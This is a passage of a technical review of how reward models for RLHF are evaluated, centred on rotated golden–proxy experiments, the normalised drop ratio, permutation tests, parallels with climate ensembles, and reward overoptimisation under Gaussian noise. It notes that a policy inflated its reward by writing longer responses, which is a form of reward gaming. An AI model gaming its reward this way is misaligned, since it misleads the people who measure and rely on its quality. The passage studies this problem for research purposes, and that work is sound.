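| B | A | 0.80 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| B | C | 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.50 |
| C | A | 0.65 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |
| C | B | 0.70 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.38 |

Accuracy is symmetric because it counts the pairs on which two models agree, but the NDR depends on which model is the proxy and which is golden. Optimising C delivers half of the gain available under A, while optimising A delivers a quarter of the gain available under C. This could happen if A rewards any well-organised answer and C rewards organisation only when the facts are right. A policy trained on C would then write organised, correct answers that also score well on A, while a policy trained on A would learn to organise its answers but might neglect the facts. Wen and colleagues found the same contrast in their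 data, where the table of accuracies is symmetric and the tables of NDRs show no obvious symmetry.

Accuracy is limited in a rotated experiment because it is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for both directions of a pair. For A and C, even the best single prediction, 0.375, misses both values by 0.125. Across the six rows, accuracy and NDR have a correlation of 0.86. This is close to the maximum of 0.87 for any symmetric measure here, because about a quarter of the variation in NDR lies between the two directions of the same pair.

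The example also shows that a study with a single golden model can miss how much its results depend on that model. The average NDR is 0.65 with A as the truth and 0.31 with C, so a researcher who used only A would report that optimising a proxy loses about a third of the gain, while one who used only C would report a loss of more than two thirds. Both would find that the more accurate proxy produces the better policy, which holds under every golden model.

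### How much evidence ninety pairs contain

The 90 pairs built from ten models are not independent observations. Each model appears in 18 of them, nine times as golden and nine times as a proxy, and each pair shares a model with 33 others. One unlucky training run therefore affects many results. If the policy trained on C in the example had gained only 0.4 under C, both NDRs with C as golden would double, to 0.50 and 0.75, even though the proxies had not changed.

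A permutation test can take this into account. The best-known one for tables of pairs is the Mantel test, which the biostatistician Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. For a rotated experiment it would go like this:

1. Compute the correlation between accuracy and NDR over all pairs.
2. Shuffle the names of the models in the accuracy table, moving each model's row and column together, and leave the NDR table alone.
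3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling names, rather than single entries, keeps each model's results together, so a model that disagrees with every other model still does so after the shuffle, under a different name. For A, B and C, a standard test that treats the six rows as independent gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.015. The permutation test gives 1/6, or 0.17, because three names allow only six arrangements and the real one has the highest correlation. With ten models there are 3,628,800 arrangements, enough to detect much weaker relations.

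Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, point out that the test's shuffling is legitimate only if the units are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them does not change the probabilities of the data. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each vary smoothly across a map, as temperature or gene frequencies do. With 50 sites and the smoothest variation, the false alarm rate, which should have been 5%, was 25% to 40%, and with 200 sites it reached 55%. Shuffling destroys the smoothness of one variable, so the test compares the real data with rougher artificial data. Biologists often add a table of distances between sites as a control. This worked in the simulations when the only structure was a straight-line trend, but did little against smooth irregular variation.

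When reward models are trained with more and more flipped labels, those with similar amounts of noise have similar labels, and both accuracy and NDR may change smoothly as the noise increases. A small p-value could then mean only that both quantities follow the amount of noise. That would still be true of these ten models, but it would be little evidence about reward models that differ in some other way.

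The margins of error that Wen and colleagues give for many of their correlations reflect uncertainty from the test set. They drew 64 versions of the test set and recorded how much the correlation varied, but used the same ten reward models throughout, so the margins don't cover the choice of models. A simple check on that choice would be to drop one model at a time, along with its 18 pairs, and see whether the correlation stays similar on the remaining 72.

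### What rotation assumes about the truth

A reward model trained on deliberately corrupted data also takes a turn in the golden role, and models with cleaner labels then count as wrong wherever they differ from it. The corrupted model can be golden because rotation examines how a difference between two reward functions leads to lost reward, and neither function has to be right for that purpose.

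The kind of difference does matter, though. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, flipping 15% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 78%. The preferred response still has a majority, so with unlimited data a clean and a noisy model would learn roughly the same order. They differ because the data are finite and the noisy model fits some of the flipped labels, so a noisy golden model is a worse copy of the same preferences. Real people also differ from a reward model in other ways, such as caring about something it never learned to detect.

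The results of the rotation depend heavily on the choice of models. Suppose the ten models are near-copies, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. They would agree on almost every pair and every NDR would be close to 1, so optimising a proxy would appear harmless, even if all ten had learned to overrate padded answers.

If one copy is replaced with a model that differs from the rest, 72 of the 90 pairs are between copies, with an accuracy and an NDR of, say, 0.98. The other 18 involve the odd model, with an accuracy of 0.65 and an NDR of 0.40. The correlation between accuracy and NDR is then exactly 1, although it rests on a single contrast between one model and a group of copies. The permutation test gives a p-value of 0.1, above the usual 0.05 threshold, because one shuffle in ten puts the odd model back in its own place.

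In the other thought experiment, the ten models are quite varied, but human preferences lie outside their range. Suppose all ten reward length to different degrees, but people don't care about it. Letting the models take turns as golden would not expose the error they share, because the ten-by-ten table only compares the models with each other.

For results from the table to apply to people, the truth must relate to the models as the models relate to one another. This is exchangeability again, now with the human reward function r₀ included alongside the models' functions r₁ to r₁₀. The joint distribution of all eleven must stay the same however they are reordered. This assumption has testable consequences. For example, the number of points that the human function adds for an extra hundred words is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks, so the chance that it is lower than all ten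 models' values is 1/11, or 9%. Believing that reward models in general overrate length therefore means rejecting the assumption.

### Model-as-truth tests in climate science

Climate scientists have used the same method for longer and have argued about it more. They have measurements of the past climate but must judge predictions of the future, much as reward model researchers have human labels for old responses but not for new ones. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes an early example from 2001, in which Räisänen and Palmer treated one climate model as the truth and predicted its response from the others. They found that a user who acted on probabilities from the whole group would face lower hypothetical costs than one who relied on a single model's forecast.

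*Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes the general procedure. Researchers remove one model from the collection and treat its output as observations. They weight or select the remaining models by how well they match its simulated past, then check the result against its simulated 21st century, which they know in full. They repeat this with each model as the truth. The test can expose a bad method. When one group selected models that matched past average temperatures, the selection also did well in the simulated future, but the improvement disappeared when the group selected models by their past temperature trends.

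According to Abramowitz and colleagues, the test is most informative when the models resemble one another about as much as they resemble the observations. They therefore recommend first removing obvious duplicates, such as several runs of one model, because a candidate that nearly duplicates the model serving as truth will match it too easily. They generally suggest using one model from each institution, while checking for near-copies submitted by different institutions. A rotation of reward models could likewise use one model per developer and per model family. Researchers could also compare how often reward models agree with each other and how often they agree with people, though disagreement among annotators lowers only the agreement with people.

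Climate scientists disagree about how models relate to the truth. On one view, each model equals the truth plus an independent error, so the average of many models should approach the truth. But the average of the CMIP3 models, a collection from research centres around the world, did not appear to converge on the observations as models were added. The blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* (2010) argues that this view also leads to an absurd result, because one could get almost perfect forecasts by building and averaging enough models, without learning anything new about the climate. The same reasoning would also imply that a developer could discover human preferences by averaging enough reward models.

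The rival view is that the truth and the models are draws from the same distribution, which is the assumption that rotation needs. A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let each model deviate independently from a common centre, with variance σ². Two models then differ by 2σ² in mean squared terms. How far the truth is from a model depends on the view one takes:

| Relation of truth to models | Mean squared distance, truth to model | Correlation between two models' errors | Loss measured by rotation |
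|---|---|---|---|
| Truth is the centre | σ² | 0 | Too high |
| Truth is one more draw | 2σ² | 0.5 | About right |
| As above, but the models share an error of variance b² | 2σ² + b² | Above 0.5 | Too low |

The last column assumes that losses grow with distance. The correlation is 0.5 because both models' errors are measured from the same truth, whose own deviation makes up half of each error's variance. Abramowitz and colleagues note that two research groups proposed 0.5 as the value to expect from independent climate models. If the models also shared an error as large as their individual ones (b² = σ²), the correlation would be 0.67.

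The last row is the worrying one for reward models because many of them share pretraining. Abramowitz and colleagues have a similar concern about climate models, and so regard success in a model-as-truth test as necessary but not sufficient. Shared biases make climate models agree with each other more than with the observations.

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013) make a weaker assumption in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*, treating the models as exchangeable with each other and "coexchangeable" with the real system. As *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (2021) explains, this implies that every model has the same covariance with the truth. This assumption is enough to combine models with observations but not for rotation, since ten reward models that overrate length by the same amount can satisfy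 it. Rotation also needs the truth to have the same covariance with a model as two models have with each other.

Researchers can at least test whether the models are exchangeable among themselves. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) leaves out one climate model at a time, predicts its response from the rest, and records where the actual response falls in the predicted distribution. These positions should be spread evenly if the models are exchangeable, and the study found no evidence that they were not. Researchers could run the same test on ten reward models by fitting the relation between accuracy and NDR on nine of them and predicting the results for the tenth. Ten nearly identical models could also pass, because the test uses no information about people.

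A failure in rotation is therefore more informative than a success. If accuracy cannot predict the NDR among reward models that differ only in label noise, there is little reason to expect it to do so when human judgments are the ground truth and the models differ in less controlled ways. The exception is when the models are so similar that their accuracies all fall in a narrow range, because even a good measure will then show a weak correlation.

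### Fixed golden models and cross-model evaluation

Wen and colleagues train all ten reward models in their rotation on versions of one public dataset, rather than training proxies on a golden model's labels as Gao and colleagues do. A low NDR therefore does not show that a proxy failed to learn its target, because the proxy was not trained to match the golden model. To train proxies on golden labels, each golden model would have to label data for nine proxies of its own, so the experiment would need 90 proxies and 100 policies, whereas the rotation trains ten of each.

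A fixed golden model suits questions about learning, such as how many comparisons a proxy needs or how large it should be. It also lets researchers always use their largest or best model as the ground truth. Rotating the roles is better for questions about measures, because a measure that works under one golden model may fail under another.

Some researchers use a simpler check, in which one reward model steers the policy and another scores the result. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a method that guides a language model's choice of each next token without retraining the model. The method reshapes the reward so that responses above a threshold score high and those below it score low. The researchers choose the threshold by treating alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.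 The check was meant to establish that the improvement was not specific to the guiding reward model.

| Guiding model | Scoring model | Ordinary guidance | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 |

The new method scored higher in all three settings, but by only 0.06 in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute the small margin to a greater mismatch between the golden and proxy models in that setting. They had all three reward models rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40.3% of response pairs differently, compared with 31.0% for UltraRM and Skywork-Llama. UltraRM's top response matched Skywork-Qwen's for 19.7% of prompts and Skywork-Llama's for 35.7%, where chance would give 10%.

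The explanation is plausible, but these numbers aren't enough to establish it. The gains of 0.31 on Skywork-Llama's scale and 0.06 on UltraRM's are in different units, and the two settings also used different decoding methods. An NDR would remove the difference in units, but computing it requires the unguided model's score and the score obtained when the scoring model does the guiding. Wang and colleagues report neither for these settings.

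They also tested a milder error by adding random noise with a variance of 1 to the guiding reward and scoring the responses with the original. With the reshaped reward, the score fell by 0.02 in one setting and did not change in the other. With ordinary guidance, it fell by 0.09 in one and rose by 0.05 in the other. This is only a loose guide to models trained on flipped labels, because fresh noise at every step can cancel out over a whole response, while memorised wrong labels cannot. A method that tolerates random errors may still have trouble with a reward model that has consistently different preferences.

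Across the three settings, each reward model happens to guide once and score once. The settings cover three of the six possible ordered pairs and no pair in both directions, so they would miss an asymmetry like the one between A and C. With one language model and one decoding method, three guided runs would be enough to compute all six NDRs if every reward model scored every run and the unguided responses.

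## What the rotated experiments found about accuracy

Proxies that agree more often with the golden model tend to produce better policies, but the most accurate proxy often doesn't produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues found this in their rotation of ten reward models. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama-3-instruct-8B. They measured accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs and used its 2,733 prompts for the policies, which they optimized with either best-of-1,280 sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

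### How well accuracy predicted the policy

The table compares accuracy with the NDR, the share of the achievable golden gain that optimising the proxy delivers.

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 if accuracy and NDR rank the golden–proxy pairs in the same order, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Its square, the share of the variation in NDR that the line accounts for, is 57% for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Kendall's can be converted into the probability that, of two golden–proxy pairs picked at random, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher NDR. This probability is about 83% for best-of-n and 73% for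 PPO.

Wen and colleagues call this correlation weak, although 0.75 is fairly high. They object to the scatter, since proxies of similar accuracy produced policies with quite different NDRs.

The mean reciprocal rank is closer to a developer's problem, which is to pick one reward model. For each golden model, take the most accurate of the nine proxies and see where its policy ranks by NDR. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on, and the result is the average over the ten golden models. A proxy picked at random would score

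(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) / 9 = 0.31

Choosing the most accurate proxy therefore works much better than chance, but it still misses the best policy at least half the time. The average of 0.633 means that the most accurate proxy came first under three to five of the ten golden models. If it had come first under six, the average would be at least 0.644, even with last place under the other four. The same arithmetic gives one to four for PPO.

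The weaker result for PPO fits Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted performance well for best-of-n but poorly for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to best-of-n being more stable and staying close to the initial policy, which makes the effects of reward model errors more predictable.

### Which test pairs predict best

RewardBench's responses come from many different models, but the reward model will have to judge responses written by the policy, so one might expect accuracy on those to be a better predictor. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

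Wen and colleagues tested the idea by building each test set from a single model's responses. Each figure is a Spearman correlation, and all except those in the last row are averaged over 64 random draws of the responses.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy's own model) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
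| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the worst prediction under best-of-n and the best under PPO. Results varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between draws, and several of these differences are small by comparison. Wen and colleagues conclude that sampling from the policy is unnecessary, which is fair for best-of-n. The PPO results could support the opposite view, although Qwen2's responses were better at identifying the single best proxy under PPO.

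The quality of the two responses seems to matter more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses by golden reward, divided them into bins, and drew the better and the worse response of each test pair from different bins. Under best-of-n, accuracy predicted the NDR best when the better response was average and the worse one was poor. Under PPO, it predicted the NDR best when the better response was good and the worse one was average. Wen and colleagues recommend pairing an average response with one that is some distance above or below it in quality.

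This advice is easier to follow in a simulation than in practice, because a developer cannot sort responses by human preference until people have judged them. It also concerns one pair of responses per prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing a wide range of chosen and rejected responses from a variety of models.

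The correlation between accuracy and the NDR also depends on the prompts. Wen and colleagues split RewardBench into five categories and found that measuring both on the same category mattered most for maths. Under best-of-n, the NDR on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on the other categories. For ordinary chat, by contrast, accuracy on the hard chat prompts predicted results better (0.682) than accuracy on ordinary chat did (0.529).

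Under PPO, maths accuracy was the worst of the five predictors of maths NDR, at 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. This is plausible because PPO updates one set of weights used for every prompt, whereas best-of-n chooses a response to each prompt separately.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. Rewording barely hurt the prediction for best-of-n, but the prediction for PPO kept getting worse as the share of changed prompts grew. Shang and colleagues later found a more severe version of this problem. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from policy gradient training, the class of methods that includes PPO, and was a much worse guide to those gains than accuracy on the training prompts.

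### Five responses instead of two

A benchmark with two responses per prompt yields one comparison per prompt, while one with five yields ten. Wen and colleagues found that under best-of-n, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and the NDR was 0.656 with five responses and 0.635 with two. Under PPO, it was 0.671 with five and 0.642 with two.

These gains are smaller than the variation between draws of the two-response test set, which had a standard deviation of 0.039 for best-of-n and 0.047 for PPO. The clearer benefit of using five responses is a steadier measurement, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.018. Reduced random error probably also explains part of the higher correlation, since random error weakens any correlation. With 2,733 comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points.

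For best-of-n, the original RewardBench pairs still did better (0.753) than any measure that used five responses. Well-chosen pairs may therefore matter more than extra responses, at least for best-of-n.

With five responses, researchers can also replace accuracy with other measures of agreement. The one that did best overall was ξ (the Greek letter xi), which the mathematician Chatterjee (2019) introduced in *A new coefficient of correlation* to measure how far one quantity is a function of another. To compute it for n responses without ties, sort them from lowest to highest golden reward and write down the proxy's rank for each, r₁ to rₙ. Then add up the jumps between neighbours:

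ξ = 1 − 3 · (|r₂ − r₁| + |r₃ − r₂| + … + |rₙ − rₙ₋₁|) / (n² − 1)

For five responses this is 1 minus an eighth of the total jump. The examples below show how it behaves.

| Proxy's ranks, in golden order | Total jump | ξ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 5 | 0.375 | 90% |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 11 | −0.375 | 40% |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0% |

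Perfect agreement scores only 0.5 because the maximum is (n − 2)/(n + 1), which approaches 1 only for large n. Chatterjee warns users about this. In the last row, a proxy that exactly reverses the golden order also gets the top score, which is a more serious problem for judging reward models. *The exact region between Chatterjee's ξ and Blomqvist's β* (2026) notes that ξ detects a functional relationship whether it is increasing or decreasing. The measure also gives only a small penalty for swapping the two best responses, a mistake that is especially likely to hurt best-of-n results.

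None of this visibly affected the results of the rotation, where every reward model learned from versions of the same labels and a complete reversal was unlikely. Wen and colleagues report that ξ had a correlation with the NDR of 0.677 for best-of-n and 0.688 for PPO. The corresponding figures for Kendall's correlation, which is accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1 when there are no ties, were 0.665 and 0.686. These differences are well within the variation between draws, so there is little reason to accept the risk of ξ for such a small gain.

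Wen and colleagues also tried a miniature version of the NDR, which measures how much golden reward is obtained by picking whichever of the five responses the proxy scores highest. It imitates best-of-n directly, but at 0.666 it predicted the result of best-of-1,280 no better than the ordinary correlations did.

The one clear failure was expected calibration error, whose correlation with the NDR was 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO. This metric measures whether a reward model is as confident as it should be. To calculate it, the researcher groups response pairs by the gap between their proxy scores and compares each group's accuracy with the Bradley–Terry prediction. If the gap is about 1, the proxy should be right 73% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% counts as an error of 7 percentage points. The researcher then averages the errors, weighting each group by its number of pairs.

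This result makes sense for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. The failure is more surprising for PPO, which also uses the size of the scores.

### A simulated annotation budget

Five responses per prompt take more work to produce and label than two. Wen and colleagues first held the total number of responses fixed. Adding responses to each prompt generally improved the prediction more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. However, this setup favours larger groups, which require more judgements for the same number of responses. In pairs, 5,000 responses provide 2,500 comparisons to label, but in groups of five they provide 10,000.

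Wen and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the number of comparisons was fixed and the annotators made mistakes. A simulated annotator chooses between two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, after dividing the gap in golden reward by a noise setting β of 0.5. The annotator picks the better response 88% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 60% of the time when it is higher by 0.2. A sorting algorithm then ranks the responses to each prompt using a sequence of these comparisons.

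Sorting takes fewer comparisons because it infers some of the order. If A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. An efficient method can rank five responses with at most seven comparisons, instead of the ten needed to compare every pair, so 7,000 comparisons cover 7,000 prompts with two responses each or at least 1,000 prompts with five. But one wrong answer can put a response on the wrong side of others that the annotator never compared it with.

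Under best-of-n, more responses per prompt still helped at the same cost, but on a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. Under PPO, more responses gave no significant advantage. The case for more responses per prompt is therefore weaker once labels cost money, and it depends on how noisy the labels are. A β of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the golden model's scores, because the same β makes an annotator nearly infallible when the scores are widely spread and unreliable when they are close together.

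### Models that differ in size or training data

The correlation also depends on how the reward models differ from one another. In the two best-of-n variants that Wen and colleagues ran without flipped labels, the correlation was much lower among models trained on growing portions of the data than among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the models trained on growing portions of the data were too similar. Their training sets overlapped heavily (the second-to-last model was trained on nine tenths of the last model's data), and the models agreed on a large share of the test pairs. The resulting narrow range of accuracies could explain much of the drop. If accuracy and NDR have a linear relation with a correlation of 0.75, shrinking the spread of accuracies to a third while keeping the same scatter around the line lowers the correlation to 0.35.

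That makes the low figure less anomalous than it looks, but it is also the figure that matters to many developers, who choose among reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores. *R-Align* gives a real example, comparing generative reward models with accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policies was 0.37 on that benchmark, and 0.38 and 0.22 on two others. A stricter score, which also took the reward model's reasoning into account, had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality on the first benchmark, so the policies differed in ways that a test could predict, but accuracy failed to predict most of the difference.

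Wen and colleagues ran one check without a golden reward model. They used each of a set of openly available reward models for best-of-32 with a Llama 3 policy, and had GPT-4o grade the answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to select better answers, though models of similar accuracy again differed considerably. This agrees with the rotated experiments, although GPT-4o is itself a stand-in for human judges.

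A later experiment in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model in successive stages of reinforcement learning, suggests one source of those differences. It compared reward models of several sizes. Their RewardBench scores tracked their quality overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat answers. The policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

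### How repeatable the PPO results are

The gap between best-of-n and PPO is hard to interpret without knowing how much the PPO result would change if someone repeated the experiment. Wen and colleagues inadvertently provide some evidence of this in an appendix, where they vary the KL penalty using the same ten reward models as in the main experiment. One of the settings is a penalty of zero, which should reproduce the main result but doesn't.

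| KL penalty | Spearman | Pearson | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, main experiment | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.517 |
| 0, penalty experiment | 0.484 | 0.698 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.746 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

The Spearman correlation differs by 0.126 between the two zero-penalty rows, and the Pearson correlation differs in the opposite direction. Wen and colleagues do not explain why. If both rows used the same reward models and test pairs, the accuracies were also the same, so the NDRs must have changed. The most likely reason is a second set of PPO runs with different random seeds, though a different stopping point or new samples for scoring could have contributed.

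The gap between best-of-n and PPO in the main results is 0.143, only slightly larger than this unexplained difference. Both PPO values are below the best-of-n value, so the direction of the gap is more believable than its size. Noise in PPO could also produce the gap by itself. Random error in one quantity multiplies its Pearson correlation with another by the square root of the share of its variance that is not error. If chance differences between runs caused 28% of the variance in the PPO results, a true correlation of 0.752 would appear as 0.64, the value Wen and colleagues measured. Accuracy would then predict the average outcome of PPO as well as it predicts best-of-n, but a developer who trains only one policy would still face that noise.

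The difference between the two zero-penalty results also undermines the appendix's conclusion that a moderate KL penalty makes accuracy a better predictor. A penalty of 0.05 raises the Spearman correlation by 0.185 over the second zero-penalty result but by only 0.059 over the first. Mean reciprocal rank falls more steadily. At a penalty of 0.10 it is not far above the 0.31 expected by chance, so accuracy still separated good proxies from bad ones but did little to identify the best one. This result rests on ten golden models, so a single drop from first place to second lowers the average by 0.05. Wen and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5, which could make training collapse.

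Other work suggests that run-to-run variation differs greatly between set-ups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between training runs with different seeds. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found far less variation in models trained to write code. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Both papers measure task success, so neither shows how much NDR varies between runs.

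*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that judging a reward model by the policy it produces makes the evaluation depend on a noisy, compute-intensive optimisation process. Running PPO three times for each of the ten reward models, for a total of 30 runs, would show how much of the scatter comes from the reward models.

### Results under different golden models

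The choice of golden model affected whether optimisation noticeably lowered the golden reward. Wen and colleagues plotted the golden reward against the divergence from the initial policy under best-of-n, first using the reward model trained on unflipped labels as golden, then the one trained with 15% of labels flipped. The golden reward hardly fell for any proxy with the unflipped model as golden, however strong the optimisation, but fell noticeably for nearly all of them with the 15% model. Some golden–proxy pairs had similar accuracies despite this difference in results.

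A researcher using only one golden model would naturally pick the one with the cleanest labels and conclude that overoptimisation was a minor problem for these reward models. Averaging over the golden models would also mislead, because the average would show a mild decline that describes neither case.

Pooling all the golden–proxy pairs into one correlation can hide something else. Consider two invented golden models, X and Y, with three proxies each:

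| Golden model | Accuracies of the proxies | NDRs, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
| Y | 0.65, 0.67, 0.69 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 |

Accuracy and NDR have a correlation of 0.91 across all six pairs, but under each golden model the more accurate proxy produces the worse policy. The correlation is high because X is easier to approximate than Y, so it doesn't help a developer choose a proxy for one fixed set of human preferences.

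The real data do not show such a reversal. The mean reciprocal rank compares proxies only under the same golden model, and for best-of-n it was twice the chance level. Still, part of the 0.753 correlation may come from differences between golden models. In Wen and colleagues' data, agreement generally rose as the labels became cleaner, so a golden model with clean labels would tend to have more accurate proxies. Computing the correlation separately for each of the ten golden models would remove this effect, and the lowest of the ten values would show how poorly accuracy can perform under an unfavourable golden model.

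## Why equally accurate reward models can produce unequal policies

Accuracy counts a proxy's errors but ignores how much each one matters, so equally accurate proxies can harm a policy by very different amounts. Wen and colleagues worked out how accuracy would relate to lost reward in the simplest case, where every error is random noise.

### Accuracy and lost reward under Gaussian noise

Suppose the proxy's score for a response is the golden score plus noise that is independent of it:

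proxy = golden + noise

Both terms are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations are σ_golden and σ_noise. This is regressional Goodhart on its own. Wen and colleagues wrote the resulting accuracy as an integral, called it too complex to solve analytically, and plotted it numerically. In fact it has a simple closed form, which their paper does not give. The derivation takes four steps:

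1. Draw two responses at random. The gap between their golden scores and the gap between their noise terms are independent normal variables. Divide each gap by its own standard deviation and plot the results as a point (u, v). Every direction from the origin is equally likely.
2. The golden model prefers the first response if u > 0. The proxy prefers it if σ_golden·u + σ_noise·v > 0.
3. The boundaries of these two conditions are lines through the origin. They cross at an angle θ, where tan θ = σ_noise/σ_golden.
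4. The models disagree when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines. Each wedge is θ wide, so together they cover 2θ of the full 2π.

Therefore

accuracy = 1 − θ/π

This is an application of Sheppard's formula, by which two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have different signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π (*On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs*, 2026). Here ρ is cos θ. According to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), Stieltjes proposed the formula before Sheppard.

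The lost reward follows from a result of Gao and colleagues. A response with a proxy score of c has an expected golden score of

c · σ_golden² / (σ_golden² + σ_noise²) = c · cos²θ

So cos²θ is the share of the proxy gain that is real. Wen and colleagues call this share the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher value means less overoptimization.

Under best-of-n, by contrast, the NDR is cos θ for every n. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Selecting on the golden model raises golden reward by m·σ_golden. The proxy's scores have a larger standard deviation, σ_golden/cos θ, so selecting on the proxy raises proxy reward by m·σ_golden/cos θ. A fraction cos²θ of that gain carries over to golden reward, which therefore rises by m·σ_golden·cos θ. This is cos θ times the gain from selecting on the golden model.

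| Accuracy | θ | Share of proxy gain that is real (cos²θ) | NDR under best-of-n (cos θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18° | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 36° | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 45° | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 54° | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 72° | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 90° | 0 | 0 |

At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is noise, but the policy still gets 71% of what the golden model could have delivered. If the assumptions behind this calculation all held, accuracy alone would determine the NDR, so equally accurate proxies would produce equally good policies. The scatter that Wen and colleagues measured means that at least one of them fails.

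### Where the noise model fails

Rotating the golden role among models creates a problem because a rotation includes both orderings of each pair, and the noise model can fit at most one of them. Suppose that model B equals model A plus noise that is independent of A. If A is golden and B is the proxy, the table applies. If they swap roles, A equals B minus the noise, but the noise is now part of the golden score and so cannot be independent of it. A response that scores c on the proxy then has an expected golden score of c, so all of the proxy gain is real. At 75% accuracy, the real share of the proxy gain is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

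Rescaling both models' scores to a variance of 1 removes this asymmetry, because the share becomes cos θ in both directions. Wen and colleagues normalised the scores before estimating the share from their best-of-n data, but their predicted curve is cos²θ. If they normalised to unit variance, which the paper does not specify, a proxy with 75% accuracy should have a share of 0.71 rather than the 0.50 on the curve. Points would then lie above the curve even if the noise model were exactly right. Wen and colleagues attribute their outliers to other kinds of Goodhart effect, but the difference in scale may explain some of the mismatch.

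Scale cannot explain the NDRs, because they do not depend on it. The noise model predicts the same NDR in both directions, but the tables of measured NDRs show no obvious symmetry. Some asymmetry could arise even with normally distributed scores, because the correlation between two models varies from prompt to prompt. The overall NDR gives more weight to prompts on which the golden model's scores vary widely, and those prompts may differ between the two models.

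The formula also assumes that the test pairs are drawn at random from the policy, but benchmark designers often choose pairs with a clear difference in quality. A proxy with as much noise as signal has 75% accuracy on random pairs, but 92% on pairs whose golden scores differ by two standard deviations. Using 92% in the formula would give the result that 94% of the proxy gain is real, when the correct figure is 50%.

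The model's most serious failure is that it never predicts the falls in golden reward that Gao and colleagues found, which also occurred in the rotation. Extremal error, which they considered the main cause, is one possible explanation.

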